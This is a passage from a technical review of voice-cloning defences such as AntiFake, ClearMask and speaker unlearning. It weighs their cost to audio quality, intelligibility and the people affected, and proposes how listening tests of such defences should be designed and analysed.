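Going from one encoder to four lowered quality by about 0.4 points. The fourth encoder lowered quality about as much as the third and stopped fewer additional clones. There is still good reason to accept the extra noise, because leaving out an encoder can make the defence weak against a particular cloning system. One three-encoder version stopped only 25% of the clones from TorToiSe.

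The loss of quality relative to unprotected speech is harder to determine. The paper's only reference is a predicted MOS of 3.45 for clean recordings from TIMIT, the collection that supplied a quarter of the speakers. Recordings protected against a single encoder averaged 3.79, and noise is unlikely to have improved them. Clean speech from the other three collections therefore probably scores higher than TIMIT's, and the true loss with four encoders is larger than the apparent 0.08.

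The 24 people in the usability test rated the protected recordings 3.54 out of 5 and transcribed every sample correctly. They transcribed the words before hearing the original, so this is good evidence that protected speech stays intelligible. However, they had unlimited time and attempts, so the result doesn't show how much effort listening took.

The same people gave AntiFake 87.6 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a product is to learn and use. An average product scores 68. Eight participants commented that the system was easy to use, and four wanted a one-click version. These results don't measure how the protected recordings sound.

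Other teams have measured much lower quality for AntiFake with the same predictor. Its recordings averaged 2.82 in the *ClearMask* tests. For single encoders, Yu and colleagues had reported averages of 3.74 to 3.84, but Kim and colleagues measured 1.86 to 2.26. The choice of recordings is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and the later teams probably ran AntiFake with a stronger perturbation. A quality comparison between two defences means little unless both run at settings that give the same protection.

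### What listeners and predictors say about newer defences

These are the average ratings that people gave to protected speech, with the unprotected baseline where there is one:

| Defence | Listeners | Scale | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 24 | 1 to 5 | – | 3.54 |
| CloneShield | 60 | 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 2.80 |
| E2E-VGuard | 36 | 0 to 5 | 4.79 | 3.52 |
| SafeSpeech | 80 | 0 to 5 | 4.76 | 3.19 |

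The SafeSpeech comparison is rough because listeners rated the unprotected clips for audio quality and the protected ones for naturalness. E2E-VGuard's comparison is cleaner and shows a large drop, almost 1.3 points, but it includes only three protected clips. E2E-VGuard nevertheless concludes that people cannot hear its noise. Elsewhere, it defines a perturbation as imperceptible if the words stay intact and the recording stays usable, even when people can tell it from the original, so a recording with an obvious hiss could qualify.

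Predicted ratings are available for a partly different set of defences:

| Defence | Predictor | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake, four encoders | NISQA | 3.45 (TIMIT only) | 3.37 |
| ClearMask | NISQA | – | 3.12 |
| RoVo | NISQA | 4.53 (rebuilt without a perturbation) | 1.97 to 2.91 |
| SafeSpeech | UTMOSv2 | – | 3.02 |

RoVo has the most useful baseline. Because it rebuilds the audio from an altered representation, either the rebuilding or the perturbation could have caused the damage. Kim and colleagues also rebuilt recordings without perturbing them and got a predicted quality score of 4.53, so the perturbation caused nearly all of the loss. That loss, 1.6 to 2.6 points, is the largest in either table.

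The loss of quality also depends on which cloning model the defence targets. RoVo's predicted quality was 2.91 against one model and 1.97 against another. In *Silence-the-Mimic*, the scores were 3.80 for one model and 2.86 for TriAAN-VC. A single average for a defence can therefore hide a difference of about one point between target models.

RoVo seems to alter the speaker's voice as well as the sound quality. Kim and colleagues had 100 native English speakers rate how alike pairs of recordings sounded, on a five-point scale from "very similar" to "very different". When both recordings were unprotected and from the same person, most answers were "very similar". When one of the two was protected, only about half the answers were "very similar" or "somewhat similar". Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that RoVo preserves naturalness and quality, but they asked about similarity, and the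 result is poor for a podcaster whose audience should recognise the voice. SafeSpeech's same-speaker rate of 98.3% looks much better, although its listeners had an easier task.

### How strength and quality trade off

Reducing a perturbation usually weakens the protection, though the amount varies. Halving the limit on each sample of the waveform should make the noise about 6 decibels quieter, a difference most people would notice. But in SafeSpeech, halving the limit also raised the average similarity between clones and the owner from 0.20 to 0.30, above the paper's threshold of 0.25, so the typical clone would get past the verifier. The word error rate of the clones fell from nearly 100% to 76%.

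In E2E-VGuard, making the noise less audible weakened protection much less. The method uses a masking model and a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Without these two restraints, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 18.5 to 12.9 dB and PESQ from 1.95 to 1.54. The similarity of VITS clones to the owner hardly changed, at 0.106 with the restraints and 0.101 without them. The restraints mainly made the clones' speech less garbled, reducing the word error rate from 90% to 66% with another model, GPT-SoVITS. Anyone who mainly wants the clone to have a different voice gets quieter noise here with almost no loss of protection.

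Recordings can also sound natural but be poorly protected. In the SafeSpeech paper, recordings protected by the older defence Attack-VC had a predicted naturalness of 4.29, compared with 3.02 for SafeSpeech. But BERT-VITS2 clones of the Attack-VC recordings still had an average similarity of 0.53 to the owner's voice, compared with 0.60 for unprotected recordings and 0.20 for SafeSpeech.

### Noise, background sound or filtering

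Most of these defences, including AntiFake, SafeSpeech and E2E-VGuard, add noise designed to be hard to hear. *Silence-the-Mimic* has an explicit trade-off, because loosening its limit on changes to audible sounds increases protection.

Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, gave up on inaudible noise. They reasoned that people expect background noise in a recording from a street or an airport, and that an attacker will find it harder to remove than a faint perturbation. Their software works as follows:

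1. A classifier identifies the kind of place in which the recording seems to have been made, or the user specifies it.
2. The software picks a real recording of such a place from a library covering ten urban settings.
3. It adjusts the volume of the background sound and a mask that controls how much of it to add at each moment, so as to lower the similarity score between the protected and original recordings.
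4. It keeps the speech between 10 and 20 dB above the background.

Sang and Liu tested four ranges of loudness:

| Speech above background | Similarity to the original recording | STOI | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 dB | 0.921 | 0.942 | 8.2% |
| 10 to 20 dB | 0.945 | 0.986 | 3.6% |
| 15 to 25 dB | 0.968 | 0.993 | 1.8% |
| 20 to 30 dB | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.9% |

The noise leaves the words clear to a speech recogniser but gives very little protection. Even at the loudest setting, the protected recording scores 0.921 for similarity to the original, far above any threshold a verifier would use. In a small test of actual clones, the average similarity to the owner fell only from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share of clones scoring above 0.7 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Those percentages would fit a test of as few as 15 clones, with three scoring above 0.7 before protection and two after.

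SceneGuard lowers speech quality substantially, to a PESQ of 2.03 to 2.22 compared with 4.64 for clean speech. White noise in the same range of loudness scored slightly worse, at 1.92. The whole case for SceneGuard is that listeners would accept noise such as traffic as part of the scene, but PESQ doesn't measure this, and Sang and Liu ran no listening test. Their speech also came from audiobooks, where listeners don't expect background noise such as airport sounds.

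E2E-VGuard's supposedly inaudible noise has a PESQ of 1.95 to 2.32, about the same as SceneGuard's deliberately audible background. The two papers used different recordings and possibly different versions of PESQ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that "inaudible" perturbations can damage a recording about as much as city noise.

ClearMask alters a recording in three steps without adding noise. It first divides the recording into 1,025 narrow frequency bands and silences the 12 whose removal most changes the input to a cloning model. It then applies audio style transfer, which alters the texture of the sound, and stops when the distortion reaches a set limit. Finally, it adds reverberation lasting no more than 30 milliseconds, because people hear such early reflections as part of the original sound rather than as an echo. It shapes the reverberation so that speaker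 encoders place the recording closer to another person's voice.

The protection appears to be strong. An ECAPA-TDNN verifier rejected at least 99.8% of clones from three open cloning systems, up from 4% to 11% without protection, and 28 listeners found fewer than 2% of clones similar to the real voice. The quality results compare ClearMask with AntiFake and with LiveMask, a faster version of ClearMask for live speech:

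| Measure | AntiFake | LiveMask | ClearMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' rating, 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 3.77 | 4.26 |
| Predicted MOS (NISQA) | 2.82 | 3.01 | 3.12 |
| STOI | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

ClearMask leads by almost two points in the listeners' ratings but by only 0.3 in NISQA's. The listeners' scale ran from "very noisy" to "imperceptible noise", which favours a defence that adds no noise. Someone who disliked the reverberation or thought the voice sounded hollow could still have given a 5. *ClearMask* attributes its modest NISQA score to NISQA's sensitivity to such coloration. If so, NISQA may have detected a loss of quality that the listeners weren't asked about.

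The STOI scores seem unreliable as measures of intelligibility. AntiFake's score of 0.34 would suggest speech that is very hard to follow, yet all 24 people in its usability test transcribed their samples correctly. ClearMask's 0.65 is also below the 0.85 that Sang and Liu treat as the minimum for good intelligibility. Reverberation disturbs the rises and falls in energy that STOI compares, so the score may exaggerate the problem. Asking people to transcribe the recordings would show whether it does.

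ClearMask currently has the best case of the three approaches, because its protection is far stronger than SceneGuard's and its listeners heard little noise. The case would be stronger with ratings of the unprotected recordings and a test of whether the speaker still sounds like the same person.

### Who pays

The cost to the audience is the best studied, but only with short clips. A hiss that someone tolerates for five seconds may be tiring over an hour, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully measure discomfort or mental effort. The evidence for the other groups is thinner:

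| Who bears the cost | What can go wrong | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | The voice sounds altered, and processing takes time | Similarity judgements for RoVo and SafeSpeech; running times for several defences |
| People with hearing loss | Speech becomes harder to follow | No separate results in these studies |
| Users of automatic captions | The software gets words wrong | Word error rates for SceneGuard and CloneShield |
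| Owners using voice login | The verifier rejects the real person | Similarity scores, but no rejection rates |
| People cloning their own voice | The clone sounds like someone else | The defence success rate |
| Customers of a model after unlearning | Clones of permitted voices get worse | Scores for retained speakers |

Processing time may matter to speakers as much as sound quality. AntiFake takes 197 seconds per short sample, so an hour-long podcast cut into 720 five-second clips would take about 39 hours. Processing clips together would shorten this. Newer methods are also faster. ClearMask takes about a minute per sample and SceneGuard 10 to 15 seconds, while *Silence-the-Mimic* reports a speed-up of up to 45 times over earlier methods.

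People with hearing loss generally need speech to stand out more clearly from noise, so they may struggle with a perturbation that others barely notice. The studies don't address this. ClearMask tested 28 listeners aged 20 to 35 with normal hearing, SafeSpeech's listeners were aged 18 to 40, and only four of AntiFake's 24 were over 50.

Hearing aids and video calls also reduce noise in speech, which can affect protected recordings very differently depending on the defence. Kim and colleagues ran recordings through four speech-enhancement programs. AntiFake's predicted quality rose from about 2 to between 3.5 and 4.3, because the software removed much of the perturbation. That would help the audience, but an attacker can remove it the same way. RoVo's perturbation was harder to remove, and its predicted quality stayed at 3.4 or below. In about 80% of answers, listeners rated the protected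 voice somewhat or very different from the original after enhancement. If an attacker can't remove a perturbation, the audience's own equipment can't either, and trying to may distort the voice further.

Captions are a particular problem with E2E-VGuard, because it is designed to make speech recognisers transcribe the wrong words. A video platform's captioning software may use the same recogniser as an attacker's transcription software. Viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing would then get wrong captions unless the speaker supplied a correct transcript. Other defences aren't designed to cause transcription errors, but CloneShield still nearly doubled a recogniser's error rate on one collection of recordings.

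The owner's voice login should normally keep working, because the owner speaks to the bank live and only published recordings are perturbed. It could fail with tools such as LiveMask, which alters speech during a call with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. If the owner leaves it on while calling the bank, the verifier receives a voice that has been shifted towards someone else's. SafeSpeech's similarity of 0.86 between protected and original recordings suggests that protected speech would pass verification comfortably, but a bank would compare different recordings made on different days.

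Voice-cloning defences can also stop people from cloning their own voice, because the perturbation works the same way whoever does the cloning. AntiFake stopped 97.7% of the ElevenLabs clones that had previously passed a verifier, and an owner using the same service and recordings should expect about the same failure rate. This could hurt someone who loses their speech to illness and has only published, protected videos to clone from. Keeping the unprotected originals avoids the problem, and the purification tools that attackers use could also help an owner who hasn't kept them.

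### The voices that unlearning should keep

Speaker unlearning doesn't alter any recordings, so it mainly risks harming the model's other users. The retrained model in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* still clones their voices, but an average over retained speakers can hide severely degraded cloning for a few.

Unlearning is most likely to harm legitimate users who sound like someone the model was made to forget, such as a brother or sister. If a model retains 1,000 speakers with a mean similarity of 0.65, and unlearning lowers ten of these similar-sounding speakers to 0.20, the overall mean falls by less than 0.005, even though those ten people can no longer use the service. Separately scoring the retained speakers closest to each forgotten voice would reveal the problem.

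An operator could also leave the model unchanged and refuse any sample that matches a list of protected voices. Clones of accepted customers would be as good as before, but the service can turn people away by mistake. If the list has 500 voices and a new customer has a 0.1% chance of wrongly matching each one, independently of the others, the service would refuse about 39% of new customers. Real matches aren't independent, but the number of mistakes would still grow with the list.

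Speakers whose voices a model has been made to forget may also be disadvantaged if they later need a synthetic voice. TruS leaves the model's weights unchanged, so an operator could presumably switch it off for a person who proves their identity. If the model had been retrained instead, the operator would need a saved copy of the old model to restore that person's voice.

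## How should a listening test of a defence be designed?

For the main task in a listening test, people can listen to a genuine recording of a speaker, then a clone saying something else, and judge whether the same person spoke both. The share who answer "same" is hard to interpret on its own, because listeners reject many unprotected clones and accept some clones of other people. A useful test therefore needs several kinds of pair, and enough voices and listeners to compare them.

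### Five kinds of pair

Every pair begins with a genuine recording of the speaker. The second recording varies, and Tang and Groh supply rough expectations for most versions:

| Second recording | "Same" answers in VIPBench | What the comparison rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Another genuine recording of the speaker | 69% | Listeners would have rejected the real person too |
| Clone from the clean recording | 59% | The cloning system failed without any help from the defence |
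| Clone from the protected recording | – | – |
| Clone from the recording with ordinary noise added | – | Any noise of that level would have worked as well |
| Clone of a different speaker | 27% | The remaining "same" answers are ordinary mistakes |

The three clones of the speaker should come from the same cloning system and say the same sentences, so that they differ only in the recording the system received. The ordinary noise should have the same power as the perturbation, and preferably the same frequency balance. If the perturbation lowers the rate from 59% to 40% and ordinary noise lowers it to 45%, the perturbation lowers it by only five points more than the noise does.

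A test of speaker unlearning replaces the clone from the protected recording with a clone from the changed model, and omits the noise condition. It also needs clones of retained speakers, made before and after the change.

The Voice Conversion Challenges are a good precedent. They are public competitions in which a single panel judges converted speech from many teams. *The Voice Conversion Challenge 2018* (Lorenzo-Trueba, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2018) had 267 listeners compare converted speech with recordings of both the target and the original speaker. It also included natural speech from both speakers, as did *Voice Conversion Challenge 2020* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020).

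Two features of the challenges are less suited to testing a defence. The main task in each had only four target speakers, which is too few to show how a defence works for people in general. The organisers also chose voices that were easy to tell apart. When a test of a defence compares the owner with a different speaker, the two should sound fairly similar, as in VIPBench, or the comparison will be too easy.

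### How much protection is that?

The drop in "same" answers can be expressed as a share of the largest drop one could reasonably expect:

protection = (c − p) / (c − d)

Here c is the same-speaker response rate for clones from clean recordings, p the rate for clones from protected recordings and d the rate for clones of different speakers. With the VIPBench rates and a fall to 40%,

protection = (0.59 − 0.40) / (0.59 − 0.27) = 0.19 / 0.32 ≈ 0.59

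A defence gives full protection if listeners accept protected clones no more often than clones of somebody else. The defence has removed 19 of a possible 32 points, or about 59% of full protection. The rate for clean clones is also 59%, but this is a coincidence.

The figure depends on which different speakers are used. If listeners accepted only 5% of the other voices because they sounded so unlike the owner's, the same 19 points would be 35% of full protection. The figure also becomes unstable when the cloning system is poor, because c and d are then close together. Researchers should therefore publish c, d and p as well. A potential victim cares most about p, and in this example four in ten listeners would still accept the protected clone.

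### How many judgements?

A test can miss a real difference if it is too small. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. For a fall from 59% to 40%, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The difference to detect is 0.19.
2. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the rate times one minus the rate. That is 0.59 × 0.41 = 0.242 for clean clones and 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 for protected ones.
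3. The bell curve gives 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power. The number of independent judgements per condition is then (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.242 + 0.240) / 0.19², or about 105.
4. Answers from one listener aren't independent, since some people say "same" more readily than others. The intraclass correlation measures how alike such answers are. If it is 0.05 and each listener gives 40 judgements, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95.
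5. 105 × 2.95 gives about 310 judgements per condition.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but listeners do differ consistently in how far they lean towards answering "same". Tang and Groh split each of 393 listeners' trials into two halves and measured this lean in each half. The two measurements had a correlation of 0.72.

Even so, 310 is probably too low. It could come from eight people, whereas ITU (2019), in its general guidance on listening tests, recommends at least 20 listeners who aren't experts. The calculation also ignores the clones. Some clones convince nearly everyone, so answers about the same clone are alike too. The spread and reliability of the VIPBench rates imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.13 for answers about one unprotected clone. With ten answers per clone, the factor becomes roughly

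1 + 39 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.13 ≈ 4.1

and the requirement rises to about 430 judgements per condition, spread over 43 clones. Five conditions then need 54 listeners with 40 judgements each. This is somewhat cautious if every listener hears all five kinds of pair, because a person's leaning towards "same" then affects every condition and largely cancels out.

A test of this size can show that a defence has an effect, but can't measure the size of that effect precisely. If the measured protection were 59%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 95%. Narrowing it to 15 points either way takes about 2,400 judgements per condition, or 12,000 in all, from 300 listeners and 240 clones per condition. Ideally, each of those clones would copy a different person's voice.

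A listening test with 12,000 judgements would be affordable, costing around $1,400 in 2020 prices at 12 cents a page. That rate comes from Zhao and colleagues, who paid about $6,900 for two panels that together completed some 59,000 pages, each with one quality rating and one similarity rating.

### What to ask

Small changes in the wording of the instructions can decide whether a test measures the voice or the damage to the recording. *GenVC* (2025) uses a single rating for the speaker's voice, speaking style and background sound, so a defence could score well just by adding hiss to the clone. *VoiceStar* (2025) tells listeners to ignore audio quality but lists "recording condition" among the things that make two speakers similar. Listeners would find it hard to follow both instructions if one recording is noisy.

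Listeners in the 2018 challenge judged whether the same speaker could have produced both samples, and were told to "listen beyond the distortion". That is a good way to test identity, but someone who answers the phone gets no such instruction. A test could give half the listeners the instruction and ask the other half a plain question. If 40% accept protected clones under the plain question and 55% accept them when told to ignore distortion, much of the protection comes from the distortion. An attacker who cleans up the audio might remove that part of the protection.

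A yes-or-no answer matches the decision a victim makes, while a scale also records doubt. The challenges combine the two by offering four answers: same or different, each either "absolutely sure" or "not sure". Adding the two "same" answers gives a same-speaker response rate, which can't be worked out from an average rating, and the "sure" answers show how many people had no doubts. Ahn and colleagues asked their raters to use all six points of a similarity scale about equally often. This helps in training software but would distort a test of a defence, because nearly all the ratings for a perfect defence should be at one end of the scale.

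The number of genuine recordings that listeners hear also matters. For a singing competition, Violeta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Analysis of the Singing Voice Conversion Challenge 2025 Evaluation Results*, gave listeners three samples of the real singer instead of one. They credit this change with part of the improvement in converted voices' scores. Listeners still accepted the real singers only about 70% of the time, so a test with extra samples still needs a genuine pair as a baseline.

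Violeta and colleagues also explain why listeners shouldn't just choose which of two references a clone is closer to. A clone can be closer to the right reference only because it is far from the wrong one. In a test of a defence, a clone might be closer to the owner's voice than to a decoy speaker's without sounding like either.

### Familiar voices and telephone lines

The main group of listeners can be strangers to the speaker, but the result should also be checked with people who know the speaker, because they may recognise the voice through damage that misleads strangers. *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels* (2026), a pilot study, offers a suitable framework. Its listeners hear familiar and unfamiliar voices in three kinds of pair: two genuine sentences from one speaker, a genuine and a synthetic sentence, and sentences from two speakers.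 They answer "same" or "different", then rate similarity from 1 to 7. A test of a defence would add pairs containing the protected and noisy clones.

Recruiting groups of friends would make this practical. In a group of five, each person can judge the other four in five conditions, giving 100 judgements. Twenty-four such groups, or 120 people, would produce 480 judgements per condition. Tests with public figures are easier to arrange, since researchers can ask listeners to name the speaker. Tang and Groh did this, and their listeners picked the right name in about 22% of trials. But listeners who know a speaker from interviews are a poor substitute for those who know the speaker personally, such as a parent.

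Friends of the speaker should also take the test without a reference recording. They would hear only the clone, be told who is supposed to be speaking, and say whether they believe it is that person. This is closer to a phone call, where listeners can compare the voice only with their memory of it.

In a telephone version of the test, every recording should pass through the same channel, including the genuine ones. If only the clones went through it, listeners could tell them apart by the sound of the line. Comparing the results with those for full-quality audio would show whether the phone line makes it harder to hear what is left of the owner's voice in the clone or harder to hear the clone's faults.

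Headphones matter more when listeners judge the protected recording, because the test measures whether they notice a faint sound. Naderi and Cutler (2020), in *An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation*, cite evidence that people can hear smaller differences on headphones than on loudspeakers. Their software could detect a headset in only 40% of sessions, so a test has to check for headphones with a listening task, such as one using sounds that differ between the left and right channels.

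### Screening listeners without removing honest ones

ITU-T P.800 is the standard for rating telephone speech in a laboratory. Its online counterpart is P.808, whose current version is ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). Neither covers speaker identity, but the safeguards in P.808 are well suited to tests of it. They include a hearing test, a check for background noise, questions with known answers and "trapping" questions that catch people who aren't listening.

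Naderi and Cutler compared their version of P.808 with an earlier laboratory test of 50 kinds of degraded speech, and the average ratings correlated at 0.95. They also ran another test on five days with different people, and participants who passed the known-answer questions gave far more consistent results than those who failed. The two groups differed in size, so the benefit is hard to quantify, but the questions seem worth including.

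Identity tests need more care, because an honest listener can get a genuine pair wrong. *SSL-GMMVC* (2026) describes a similarity test that included one genuine same-speaker pair among 21 trials and excluded anyone who gave that pair the lowest of four ratings. A stricter rule that excluded everyone who answered "different" would artificially raise the baseline and leave a panel unusually willing to say "same".

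Two excerpts from one recording make a safer check, but listeners still answered about 9% of these wrong. A test that required correct answers on three such checks would exclude roughly a quarter of honest listeners. Better checks are a clip played twice, a man's voice paired with a woman's, or a spoken instruction to press a certain button.

A listening test also needs to limit how many trials each person can complete. VIPBench had no such limit, and ten of its 1,290 listeners gave 30% of the answers. The 2018 challenge allowed each person at most ten sets of trials.

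### Listener and speaker effects

A simple comparison of percentages treats every answer as a separate piece of evidence, which can make a difference look more certain than it is. *High Frequency Safeguard and Weighted Objective Scoring Bandwidth Extension* (2026) compares two systems that restore missing high frequencies, using quality scores for 1,000 utterances. Counting each utterance separately gives a p-value of about 0.00000005, which looks like very strong evidence of a difference, but counting each speaker once gives 0.469, which is no evidence of one.

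A mixed-effects logistic model avoids this problem while using every answer:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = condition + listener + speaker + speaker-by-condition

P is the probability of a "same" answer. The listener term accounts for people who say "same" more readily, and the speaker term for voices that are easier to clone. The last term lets the defence's effect vary between speakers. Without it, strong protection of a few voices could be mistaken for protection of everyone. Yang and colleagues used a speaker term when they compared embedding distances for accented and standard voices, because each speaker appeared with three cloning systems.

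The researchers should choose the main comparison, the number of listeners and the rules for excluding them before they see the data. The obvious main comparison is between protected and clean clones. The 2020 challenge compared every system with every other and applied the Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) warns that such corrections can hide real differences. A test with one main comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't need a correction.

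Cooper and colleagues also advise against comparing mean opinion scores from separate tests, since the other samples in a test affect how people rate each one. The same caution applies to same-speaker response rates. If a team wants to show that its defence beats AntiFake, the same panel should hear both, at settings where listeners perceive an equal loss of quality.

### A separate test of the protected recording

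The protected recording needs its own test because, unlike the clone, it should still sound like its owner.

ITU-R BS.1116 is the relevant standard for testing audibility, since it covers small faults in high-quality audio. The listener has the original as a known reference and hears two more versions, one of which is the original again. The listener must identify the altered version and grade the fault from "imperceptible" to "very annoying". BS.1534, the standard for MUSHRA tests, suits larger faults. Cooper and colleagues point out that a true MUSHRA test of synthetic speech is impossible because there are no proper anchors (deliberately poor versions). Protected recordings don't have this problem, because a muffled copy of the original can serve as an anchor.

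Trained listeners are preferable for testing a defence. According to ITU guidance, non-experts can become experts after long exposure to a fault, so experts give a quicker indication of how people will react in the long term. Regular listeners to a protected podcast would have that kind of exposure.

A claim that nobody can hear the perturbation requires an equivalence test. Suppose listeners pick out the altered version in 10 of 16 trials. That isn't significantly better than guessing, but the true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 85%, so the result doesn't show that the change is inaudible. In an equivalence test, researchers set a limit on the success rate in advance and check whether the data rule out anything above it. If the limit is 60% correct, equivalent to hearing the difference in a fifth of trials and guessing in the rest, about 150 independent trials give an 80%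 chance of passing the test when the change is inaudible.

Testing whether protection preserves the speaker's identity needs the same approach. Listeners compare a genuine recording with a protected recording of a different sentence, and the baseline is the 69% rate for two genuine recordings. If protection causes no real drop in this rate, showing that any drop is less than ten points takes about 265 independent judgements per condition, and showing that it is less than five points takes about 1,060. Using the same listeners or speakers more than once raises both numbers.

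### Consent and distress

Cloning a private person's voice for a test requires that person's consent, including agreement on who will hear the clones and when the team will delete them. Tang and Groh cloned public figures from public recordings with the approval of an ethics board. They acknowledge that knowing which clones people accept could help fraudsters. This risk is greater when a team tests a defence, because the most informative clips are clones that succeeded despite it. The team could publish the listeners' answers and similarity scores openly and give the audio only to researchers who agree to conditions.

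Listeners in the main group shouldn't know in advance that some voices are synthetic, since knowing would make them more suspicious than most people are on the phone. They can agree to a study of voice recognition and learn its full purpose afterwards. Simulated emergencies need stricter limits, because playing parents a clone of their frightened child could cause real distress. An ordinary request, such as a change of dinner plans, would test recognition without that distress.

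### Can trained software replace the panel?

Software trained on listeners' judgements is cheaper than a listening test and generally predicts perceived similarity better than an ordinary verifier, but its errors are still large. After training on VoxSim, Ahn and colleagues' predictor came within half a point of the listeners' average on the six-point scale for only 42% of pairs, up from 32% before training. Deja and colleagues' model typically missed by 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while two halves of their listening panel differed from each other by about 8.

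Training doesn't always help much. Tang and Groh fitted several functions to the embeddings using their listeners' answers, and the best correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.68. The training data also go out of date quickly. *SVSNet+* (2024) describes a predictor trained and tested on ratings from the 2018 and 2020 challenges, whose systems are several generations old.

None of these predictors was trained on clones of protected recordings. A team could collect listeners' answers for several defences, train a predictor on all but one defence and test it on the one left out. The test should check whether the predictor overestimates or underestimates acceptance more for protected clones than for clean ones. An error that affects only protected clones would look like a difference in protection, while an equal error on both would have little effect on the measured drop in acceptance.

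Until someone has done this, machine scores are useful mainly for deciding what to test on people. Violeta and colleagues used them similarly, because their budget covered listening tests for only one experimental variant per team. A defence team might try 50 settings, score the clones with verifiers that the defence didn't attack, and drop any setting whose clones score as high as those from the noise control. This rule could wrongly discard a defence that changes rhythm or accent, which embeddings capture poorly, so such a defence should be tested on listeners whatever its scores.

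A listening test should include some randomly chosen clones with very low scores, even though playing people only the clones that score close to the threshold would save money. In VIPBench, the distance between Resemblyzer's score and its cutoff had a correlation of only 0.34 with how much listeners agreed about a pair.
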